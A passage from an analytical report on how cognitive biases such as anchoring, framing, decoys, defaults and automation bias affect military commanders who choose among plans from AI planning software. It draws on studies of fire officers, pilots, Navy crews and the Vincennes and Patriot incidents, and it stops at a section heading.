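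Anchoring has replicated well. Richard Klein and colleagues put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 2014 and found large effects. Experienced professionals are susceptible too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues in which legal professionals rolled dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled a low one.

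A planning program's estimate is more useful than a dice roll, so a commander who moves towards it may be right to do so. Suppose she expects a plan to cost six casualties, the program predicts two, and she settles on four. She has moved half of the distance, which researchers call a weight of advice of 0.5:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (4 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 0.5

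If the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, moving halfway is the best policy. It is worse if both estimates rely on the same faulty intelligence report, because the program's agreement then adds no evidence.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. The experts were also more accurate overall with the AI. The experiment had no condition with random numbers, so it can't show whether the experts were anchoring or sensibly using good advice. A commander would probably lean on a program's figures more with two minutes to decide than with an hour,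 but that is an inference from pathology.

### Survivors and losses

Framing is the effect on people's choices of describing the same outcome in different ways. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, is about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22 per cent chose it when they were described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die.

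A planning display also has to describe outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. Suppose a damaged ship has a crew of 30. One rescue plan saves 10 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Commanders would tend to prefer the first plan if the display's column were headed "crew saved" and the second if it were headed "crew lost".

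Klein and colleagues also repeated the disease problem and found an effect about half as large as the original. Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and the effect disappeared in his experiments when he added "exactly". Other researchers found that it persisted after such clarifications. A display that says exactly 10 will live and exactly 20 will die would at least remove the ambiguity.

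*When Do Their Casualties Count?* (Roblyer, 2009) reports one of the few related experiments with military participants. Roblyer told some of 187 American officers and defence civilians that their side was winning the war and others that it was losing, then asked whether they would support an airstrike. The framing made no overall difference, but when the target was valuable and the strike would probably kill 30 civilians, 75 per cent of those told they were losing supported it, compared with 54 per cent of those told they were winning.

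That comparison involved only about 56 people, and a second measure, which included how certain they were, just missed statistical significance. Across the whole experiment, only 78 per cent of participants correctly recalled whether their side was winning. News that a war is going badly can also be a good reason to value a target more, whereas changing "saved" to "lost" adds no information. Roblyer's result suggests that context influences officers in hard cases, but it does not show that they would be swayed by the wording of a casualty column. The facts of the strike clearly mattered to them, since support was 72 per cent when 5 civilians were at risk and 54 per cent when 30 were.

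### A weak third plan

The decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, occurs when adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose plan P scores 80 for mission effect and 40 for crew safety, and plan Q scores 40 and 80. A third plan, the decoy, scores 75 and 35. It is worse than P on both criteria but worse than Q on only one, so it may make P look good even though nobody would choose the decoy itself. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the effect in 1982, using choices among products such as cars, restaurants and beers. On average, adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the option it resembled by about nine percentage points.

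Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, called such effects a general feature of human choice. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, could not replicate that study's result, and concluded from 38 studies of their own that the decoy effect seldom appears outside very artificial choices. They found it in four of five tests that described every option only with numbers, but in none of 27 tests with more realistic options, such as drinks people could taste or hotel rooms shown in photographs. In one experiment, a decoy raised the share of people choosing a risky gamble from 21 to 37 per cent when the odds appeared as numbers, but only from 34 to 35 per cent when a shaded wheel showed the same odds.

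These failures are only partly reassuring for military planning. A map of three routes resembles the realistic options, but a table that scores each plan for mission effect and safety is close to the all-number format in which decoys worked. The effect may still be small in practice. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain and found that inferior wines shifted preferences by roughly 1 per cent. That estimate is approximate because the researchers had to infer which wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought that day.

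*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested similar effects in a fictional crisis with 2,957 American adults, recruited online without regard to military experience. They could continue a ground war against Iran that the United States would eventually win, or end it sooner with a nuclear strike. The researchers randomly offered each participant either a strike expected to kill 100,000 civilians or one expected to kill 2 million. Later, everyone chose again from a list of both strikes and the ground war.

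| Choice | First offered the 100,000-death strike | First offered the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| Strike, when only one was on offer | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Smaller strike, from the full list | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Larger strike, from the full list | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Either strike, from the full list | 32.2% | 40.0% |

The larger strike did not work as a decoy, because support for the smaller one fell slightly when the larger one was added to the list. In the other group, adding the smaller strike raised total support for a nuclear attack from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent. The researchers attribute the increase to the comparison between the two death tolls. But a person who thinks 100,000 deaths are acceptable and 2 million are too many can consistently accept the smaller strike and refuse the larger one.

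The difference between the groups in the last row is harder to explain that way. Both groups ended with the same three options, yet people who had started with the deadlier strike chose a nuclear attack 7.8 percentage points more often. Seeing 2 million first may have made 100,000 seem small. Or, since many people in the other group had already refused the smaller strike, they may have wanted to be consistent. Either way, the first list affected choices from the second, which matters for any planning program that lets a commander reject its plans and run it again.

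### The plan in the middle

In 1989 Itamar Simonson reported that products became more popular when they were the middle option, a pattern known as the compromise effect. In an experiment he then ran with Tversky, people split evenly between a camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When the researchers added a third at $470, 57 per cent chose the middle camera and 22 per cent the cheapest. Later consumer studies have often found the effect too, but its size varies with the product and the attributes on offer.

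In the setter model, adding a plan the commander would never choose makes no difference, but the compromise effect suggests it might. If a list has plans at 30 and 75 on the scale of force, adding a third at 95 puts the plan at 75 in the middle and may make it look moderate. The nuclear experiment is some evidence against this. The smaller strike lay between the ground war and the larger strike but did not gain support in the group that had already considered it. But the experiment covered only one scenario, and the participants had already committed to an answer.

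### Preselected plans and places on the list

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. Only 42 per cent agreed when they had to opt in, but 82 per cent remained donors when they had to opt out. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 default studies and found a considerable average effect, although the effect varied widely and some studies found none.

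A program creates a default if it highlights plan 2 and sends it to the units unless the commander intervenes. It can also create one less openly. Talbert warns that approval becomes the default if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five. He offers no data, but his example fits the civilian finding that defaults influence choices partly because changing them takes effort.

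Position on a list has a smaller effect, at least in elections. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick's 1998 study of Ohio elections, where the order of names varied between precincts, found that candidates gained about 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first. Search engines may be a closer comparison, because people expect the best result at the top. In a 2007 study, Bing Pan and colleagues secretly rearranged Google's results, and students favoured the higher links even when those links were less relevant.

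If officers choose the top plan 70 per cent of the time, they may be relying sensibly on a good ranking. Evaluators could test this by shuffling the list in some exercises. With three plans in random order, each position should receive about a third of the choices if position had no effect. If the top position received half, the officers would be responding to position. Such a test would be well worth running because the evidence on defaults and list position comes from civilians.

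### Why a single score attracts attention

Players in CSBA's wargames focused on the figure of merit, a single score for each plan, when they chose between plans. Three plans rated on four criteria give a commander 12 figures to compare and several trade-offs to make, while a single score for each plan gives her three figures and an obvious winner. The criteria can also be hard to judge in isolation. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* found that, when few American troops were at risk, support among people who saw only one strike was almost the same whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. A score out of 100 has a familiar scale, so it may seem more meaningful than a casualty figure that deserves more thought.

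A score can also make a trivial difference look decisive. In the earlier radar example, plan A scored 0.72 and plan B 0.70. If each total has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.05 and the errors are independent, plan A has only about a 61 per cent chance of being the better plan, even if the weights are right. A display that showed the two plans as nearly tied would give the commander a reason to look at civilian protection, on which plan A did much worse.

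Scores work best when they predict something that people can later check. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons between expert judgment and formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology, and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. A score for the chance that a missile will hit could help a commander in the same way. But if a score combines hits with civilian deaths, no later observation can show that the weights given to each were correct.

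*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an Army experiment in which two teams of eight officers made plans, one by hand and the other with decision aids. The plans were of comparable quality, and the researchers saw no sign that the aids encouraged a cookbook approach. This is somewhat reassuring about officers who plan with numbers, but with only one team in each condition, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. It also did not compare displays with and without a score.

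### What a confidence percentage tells the commander

A figure such as "90% confidence" could mean the chance that a building is the right target, the chance that the plan will succeed, or how much higher the program scored this plan than the others. Even if the meaning is clear, the figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 recommendations marked 90% are right. If only 70 are right, a commander who approves ten of them will expect about one to be wrong, when on average three will be.

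Good confidence figures can improve people's decisions, but they don't always. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave instructor pilots in a flight simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change as conditions changed had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a bad response than those who knew only its overall reliability. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence figures helped people judge when to trust an AI in an income-prediction task but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

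Talbert wants software to show its recommendation but hide its confidence percentage until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. This would keep a high percentage from influencing that judgment, but the recommendation itself could still anchor it. For the judgment to be independent, the software would have to hide both, which would take more time.

Kodilkar suggests a different adjustment. If a program is very confident that an enemy action is unlikely, but the action could ruin the mission, he would have the program report lower confidence so that planners do not dismiss the danger. The aim is sensible, but the figure would then combine the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the consequences. A commander who saw 60 per cent could not tell whether the intelligence was weak or the threat was grave. Separate figures for the evidence and the consequences would serve her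 better.

### Experience, accountability and real stakes

A commander responsible for people's lives may think harder than a student choosing a camera, and there is some evidence that experience helps. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied less on the AI, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports some evidence that 236 West Point cadets judged when to trust AI better than similar members of the public. But the dice still influenced Englich's legal professionals, who were also experienced.

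High stakes seem to slow people down without making them much less biased. In an experiment in Nairobi, published in 2023, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered very large payments to some of the 1,236 students taking part. Those students took about 40 per cent longer to answer but improved only slightly or not at all on four kinds of bias, including anchoring. Money is an imperfect substitute for lives, and a commander also has training and colleagues to draw on. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that high stakes will correct for a bad display.

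Accountability can improve or worsen a decision. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain their decision process to an audience whose views they do not know. Simonson found that the decoy and compromise effects tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choices, probably because a middle or clearly superior option is easy to defend. A commander who expects a senior officer to question her may pick the highest-scoring plan for the same reason, especially if she thinks that officer trusts the software.

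## How experienced commanders choose without a list

The experiments on decoys, defaults and rankings start by giving people a set of options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein began studying people who are rarely given any, such as fire officers with seconds to decide where to send a crew. He found that they hardly ever compared options. His explanation, the recognition-primed decision model, has had some influence on the American military. Klein (1997) reports in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* that the Army changed its staff manual to encourage recognition as well as analysis. According to Shattuck and Miller, the Army also drew on this research in its 2003 manual on command.

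### From cues to action

In the model, a commander notices cues, such as the colour of smoke or the height of an approaching aircraft, and recognises a familiar type of situation. She then knows which goals are realistic, which further cues matter, what should happen next and what people usually do. In the simplest case, which Klein thinks is probably the most common, she takes the usual action at once.

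Her expectations also help her notice when she has misread the situation. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was very hot but oddly quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the researchers think he reacted to a mismatch with the usual pattern. In the model, a commander with more time may compare possible explanations of the facts, though she does not compare plans.

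If a commander has doubts about the usual action, she imagines carrying it out. She adopts it if it seems to work, changes it if she can fix the flaw, and otherwise rejects it and considers the next most typical action. Another officer in the study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastened from the front, and turning her over would have endangered her and his crew. A standard strap had the same problem, and he could not find a simple way to adapt it. He then thought of the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and ordered one. He decided in less than a minute, without comparing any two options with each other.

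The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a simple rope. His method had quickly given him a plausible plan, but a list that included the rope would have been useful.

The model also affects what should count as a decision. Klein (2008) defines making a decision as committing oneself to a course of action where plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never identifies or compares them. On this definition, a commander who considers only one plan can still make a decision. But the definition is too broad, because it also covers someone who approves a plan without reading it. The fire officer did more than that, since he tested each idea against what he knew and was ready to drop it.

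### What the fire officers reported

Klein and his co-authors interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 decision points, and the officers had taken less than a minute over 132 of them. The researchers reported separately on one very large fire, at an oil pumping station, which accounted for 22 of the decision points.

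| How the officer reached the decision | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Chose from options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Overall, the officers relied on recognition in 81 per cent of cases and compared options in 12 per cent. When they compared options, they usually considered only one or two factors, such as safety or speed.

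These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted decisions. They recorded a decision point wherever the officer could have done something else, whether or not he had thought of it. If he saw no alternative, they suggested some, including ones that only a novice would consider. If 50 of the 127 recognition cases had no serious alternative, excluding them would raise the share of decisions in which officers compared options from 12 to 17 per cent, still a small minority.

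The coding also involved a good deal of judgment. It took three to seven hours per incident. The researchers did not formally test whether two people working separately would code an incident the same way, but colleagues read and criticised each other's work. However, the researchers had expected officers to compare two options at a time, and their interviewers looked for signs of deliberation before considering other explanations. The researchers also chose difficult incidents, which should have made comparison more likely.

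Interviews after the event have limits that better coding would not remove. Eleven of the incidents were more than three years old, and an officer may have considered and dismissed an option too quickly to remember it. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from a range of experiments that people often cannot accurately report what influenced their behaviour. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked officers to reconstruct what they saw and thought at particular moments rather than explain their motives, but they still treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses and not as firm evidence for the model. They did not assess whether the decisions were correct, so the study cannot show that recognition works better than comparison.

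### Navy crews and chess players

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, used similar interviews with 31 experienced personnel from Navy cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system. They identified 183 decisions in 14 real incidents, of which 103 were about what was happening, such as whether an aircraft was a threat. For decisions about what to do, the officers generated 95 per cent of their options by recognition and compared several options only 5 per cent of the time. If the other 80 decisions were all about what to do, the officers compared options in about four of them. Klein gives a figure of under 5 per cent for the later journal paper by Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*.

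Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, cite an analysis of the same kind of crews in which commanders chose actions 94 per cent of the time by recognising which tactics applied under the rules of engagement. Other people had written those rules and planned many of the responses in advance. A commander with no list on her screen may therefore still be choosing from a set of options she learned in training, although she has had time to become familiar with them.

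Recognition was less dominant in some other groups. Klein reports that it accounted for 50 to 95 per cent of decisions in studies of tank platoon leaders, brigade planners, design engineers and several kinds of firefighter, but that people in all these groups rarely compared options.

None of these figures shows that the first idea is good. Chess is a better test, because strong players and computers can rate each move. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked players to think aloud about difficult positions. The first moves the players considered were much better than moves picked at random from all the legal ones. This supports the model's central claim that experienced people think of a workable option first. But random moves are a fairly weak comparison, since many legal chess moves are terrible.

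A harder test is whether the first idea is better than the ones that follow. In a 2022 study of 34 chess players, including grandmasters, Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues found that it was. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 92 weaker but still experienced players. These players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to settle on the best one. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and they kept the first move only 37 per cent of the time.

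In the study by Raab and colleagues, experts gave the players' moves an average rating of 2.3 under time pressure and 2.9 without it, on a scale where the best move in each position earned 5. Thinking seems to have helped, although the study concludes that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones. A commander's first idea may therefore be excellent if she is the equivalent of a grandmaster, but only a reasonable starting point if she is the equivalent of a competent club player.

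### Planning from one idea

In the late 1990s, Klein and John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, proposed the Recognition Planning Model, which starts with one plan instead of the several that the formal staff process compares. The commander and planners work out the mission and, at the same time, a basic concept for achieving it. The staff then fills in the details and tests the plan in a war game against an enemy. If the plan holds up, they write the orders; otherwise, they fix it or start again. Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and researcher, developed a similar method called Planning Under Time Pressure.

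The main attraction of developing one plan at a time is speed. If a staff needs an hour to develop a plan and another to wargame it, three plans take six hours and one takes two. Even if each plan independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing the wargame so badly that the staff must start again, the average time is only 2.5 hours. The staff can use the time it saves to improve the plan, or let subordinate units start preparing earlier. But once the first plan passes, the staff may never look for a much better one.

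Thunholm compared his method with the standard process in exercises with Swedish officers and reported faster planning without a clear loss of quality. In a 2004 *Military Review* article, Karol Ross, Klein and others reported that officers in an American Army trial could use the Recognition Planning Model and planned quickly. These tests were small and involved the methods' own developers, so they are better evidence that single-plan methods are practical than that their plans are as good as those from the standard process.

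These methods also let the commander direct the planning from the start, because she contributes the concept herself instead of waiting for three finished plans. But her blind spots then shape the plan too, and a staff that has spent hours refining her idea may be reluctant to tell her it is a bad one.

### What this means for planning software

Planning software that ranks options supports a comparison that experienced people seldom make under time pressure. Klein and his co-authors predicted in 1988 that commanders would either ignore aids that supplied options or perform worse with them when time was short. They expected better results from aids that helped commanders understand the situation. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, therefore advises designers to find out how operators make their difficult decisions. For example, a designer who is told that the operator must "protect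 an aircraft from threats" also needs to know that the operator will weigh how soon the nearest threat will arrive against how soon the nearest friendly fighter can.

The prediction that people would ignore supplied options has not held up well. The players in CSBA's wargames mostly accepted the software's plans, though they were commanding unfamiliar forces and may have had no ideas of their own to prefer. None of the officers in the fireground study chose from a list that someone else supplied, but that may be only because officers at a fire are not given lists, so the study cannot settle the question either.

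The Navy tried the alternative that Klein favoured after the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. It funded a display to help officers recognise what an aircraft was doing. The designers left as much of the decision as possible to the officers, so the display filtered little of the data. It showed each aircraft's past movements and the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. Eight expert teams each played two scenarios with an early version and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, took more defensive action against imminent threats and spent less time asking one another what was going on.

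This is encouraging, but Morrison and colleagues compared the display with the Navy's existing screens, not with a ranked list of plans. The teams also disliked a set of coloured squares meant to support recognition by showing how closely an aircraft matched known threats, and the designers dropped them. The officers may have preferred to do the matching themselves, or the squares may just have been badly designed.

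A commander who does get a ranked list may consider the plans one at a time instead of comparing them. She may imagine carrying out the first plan, accept it if it seems to work, and otherwise move to the next. If each of three plans has an independent 80 per cent chance of passing this test, she will choose the first 80 per cent of the time, the second 16 per cent and the third about 3 per cent. Shuffling the list would not change the share each position gets. Evaluators who found that officers strongly favoured the top position might therefore blame deference to the software when the officers were testing the plans in order and stopping at the first that seemed to work.

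For such a commander, the order of the list matters more than the scores. If she accepts any plan worth at least 60 to her, and the list contains plans worth 65, 90 and 70 in that order, she will take the first. A program that followed her priorities would have put the plan worth 90 first.

The commander must also be able to imagine the plan. In his 1998 book *Sources of Power*, Klein observed that people's mental simulations seldom had more than about three moving parts and six steps. A composed plan with thirty drones and four simultaneous tasks far exceeds that. She could still test a simplified version, in which one group jams the radar while another attacks, but a fatal problem might lie in the details she left out.

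A machine's plan could also take the place of the commander's own first idea. Commanders who decide by recognition usually stop searching once they find a workable option. If that option comes from the software, a commander may never think of the one she would have had alone. This is an inference from the model, and the interviews with fire officers and Navy crews could not test it because they did not compare people who saw a machine's plan first with people who did not. Research on naturalistic decision making has concentrated on people and paid less attention to the technology they use. Experiments in other fields on early machine suggestions give some idea of how large the effect might be. A designer who wanted to avoid it could have the software ask for the commander's plan before showing its own.

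Losing her first idea could help a commander if it came only from habit. The loss matters most when the idea draws on something the program does not represent, such as enemy morale.

### When a first idea deserves trust

In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman published a joint paper on when people should trust expert intuition. They largely agreed, even though Klein had spent much of his career praising such intuition and Kahneman had spent much of his documenting its errors. They set two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn which cues matter. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

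Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. One officer in the fireground study knew that if his hoses were hitting the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it stayed dark, he realised the fire was deeper inside the building. An officer who sees this at hundreds of fires can learn a lot from it.

Commanders of large forces rarely get feedback like this. Major wars are uncommon, each one differs from the last, and a general may fight in only one. The result of a plan may take months to become clear, and it may depend on luck or the enemy's mistakes. Exercises provide more practice, but if a simulation exaggerates the effect of jamming, commanders who train on it will learn to rely on jamming too much. An officer can also have good intuition for some parts of a job and not for others. A captain who has flown hundreds of patrols may judge a pilot's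 fatigue very well but have no sound basis for predicting how a foreign government will react to a strike.

The pumping station fire shows what can happen when experienced people have no patterns to draw on. A huge oil tank ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and companies from six small towns arrived to find no water at the site and very little foam. None of their officers had seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, then paused on the third to plan. One recalled that "our heads were like stone". The fire took a week to contain, largely with the help of consultants who had experience of such fires and could immediately see what to do.

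At the pumping station, officers compared options or constructed new ones in 12 of 22 decisions, versus 17 of 134 in the other incidents. Unfamiliarity was probably not the only reason, because they also had more time and usually made these decisions in groups. But the difference fits the model, in which people deliberate when they do not recognise the situation.

A commander in mosaic warfare could often be in the same position. If software gives her a new combination of drones, ships and sensors for each mission, she can't have learned from experience how that combination behaves. This is a strong argument for machine-made options, because she has little good intuition for them to displace.

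Her lack of experience also makes the software's plans harder for her to check. The consultants at the pumping station had dealt with similar fires, but a planning program may have been trained only in simulation. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are useful for testing the program too. A simulation gives it a regular environment and feedback on millions of battles, but if the simulated radar crews never switch off their radar and hide, the program will not have learned how to respond when real crews do.

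## Whether people catch a bad machine recommendation

A planning program whose simulations never included a hiding radar crew may still recommend a plan for attacking one, and the plan may be bad. The commander's approval is a safeguard only if she notices that the plan is bad. Since the 1990s, researchers have planted errors in a computer aid's advice and counted how many people follow the bad advice, to test whether people notice.

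Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a route through a minefield because the program recommends it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, for example by overlooking a minefield that the program didn't flag.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even though it forecast better than they did. But Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Neither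 fault is a fixed human trait, so results depend a good deal on the details of each experiment.

### An aid that students knew was imperfect

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

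Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed every one.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the research in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, as these average scores show. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

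| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats all events as equally important, which is reasonable for a classroom simulator but not for a strike.

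The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They may have followed it anyway because they were busy with the joystick and it saved them from checking a gauge. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce these errors. In a 2000 article, Skitka and colleagues reported that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

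### Thirty pilots and a suggested route

An older experiment more closely resembles choosing a military plan, because its participants were professionals who had to pick one route from a great many. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which bad weather threatened a flight that had just taken off. The pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to decide what the aircraft should do.

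The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of three versions of a planning program:

- With the sketching version, pilots drew a route point by point, and the program worked out fuel, arrival time and altitude.
- With the request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- With the automatic version, a suggested route was on the screen from the start, and pilots could accept it, ask for another or draw their own.

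In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area. In the second, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Oakland to Joliet, and pilots could go around it to the north or south.

| Number of pilots out of 10 | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the program's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: explored more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
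| Case 2: went north, the more efficient way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: explored both north and south in detail | 8 | 5 | 4 |

All 30 pilots went north in the first case, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed further from the storm. At one point on the map, they had to choose the next leg and could see that the shorter one passed close to the forecast storm. Several wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on a national map, saw that it missed the storm and accepted it.

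Nine out of ten pilots in the automatic group looked at the radar, the same number as in the sketching group, but they never had to make the choice that prompted the others to think about the forecast. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. They had not expected the difference in this case because, as designers, they had also overlooked that the storm might move.

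Asking for a route had much the same effect as receiving one unasked. The pilots in the request group looked at the weather before asking the program, and nine out of ten still took its route. Commanders who enter a task, think about it and then call up a list of plans may likewise have considered the problem carefully without working through any of the choices inside a plan.

Accepting the suggestion in the first case wasn't a mistake, since all the northern routes were reasonable. In the second case, accepting it helped. The storm cell at the southern end of the line looked smaller than the northern one, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the sketching pilots went south, three of them without checking the wind, and their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel.

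In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program's automatic suggestion passed between two severe storms that could grow and join up. The program chose this route because it treated the forecast as certain and its default settings ruled out any turbulence or rain. If a pilot relaxed those settings to allow a little of each, the program suggested a safer route to the west.

Layton and colleagues predicted that some pilots in the automatic group would accept the bad route. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, concluded in a 2004 review that pilots in the experiment had relied too heavily on the computer's plans and accepted clearly inferior ones.

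With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects. Even if four pilots in one group had chosen a bad route and none in another had, the difference would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). The researchers found no sign that more experienced pilots behaved differently. The pilots had about an hour and a half for four cases, and they could always draw their own route, an option the players in CSBA's wargames did not have.

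### Decisions with little time

Cummings's review, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, argues that time pressure makes people more likely to miss a bad recommendation. Once a computer has offered a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it, and having only a few minutes to decide gives them more reason not to. She draws mainly on earlier experiments and accidents.

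In a small experiment published in 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues had eighteen people match weapons with targets in a simulated command post, a task close to that of a planning staff. One aid organised the information about the units, while others recommended pairings. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy fell further if the aid recommended pairings than if it organised information. When the aids were less reliable, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy.

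In 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter about to attack. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending, and one reported a military code that may have come from another aircraft at the airliner's departure airport. Fogarty thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the mistake.

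Aegis gave the crew the correct altitude and code, but they seem to have misread the data because they expected an attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* presents the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also describe it as a bias against automation. That label fits only loosely, because there is little sign that anyone considered a correct recommendation and turned it down.

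In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the British accident report, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

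The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that a chain of human and technical failures had caused the Patriot accidents. It also noted that, with some 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and the crew gave the required approval to engage without catching the error.

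Kahn and colleagues partly blame Army and Navy policies. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default and training relied on drills, while the Navy had several sailors evaluate each contact even when Aegis could do so automatically. This explanation is plausible, but two accidents in different wars can't establish it. A general instruction to distrust the machine might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the machine's data were right.

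### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

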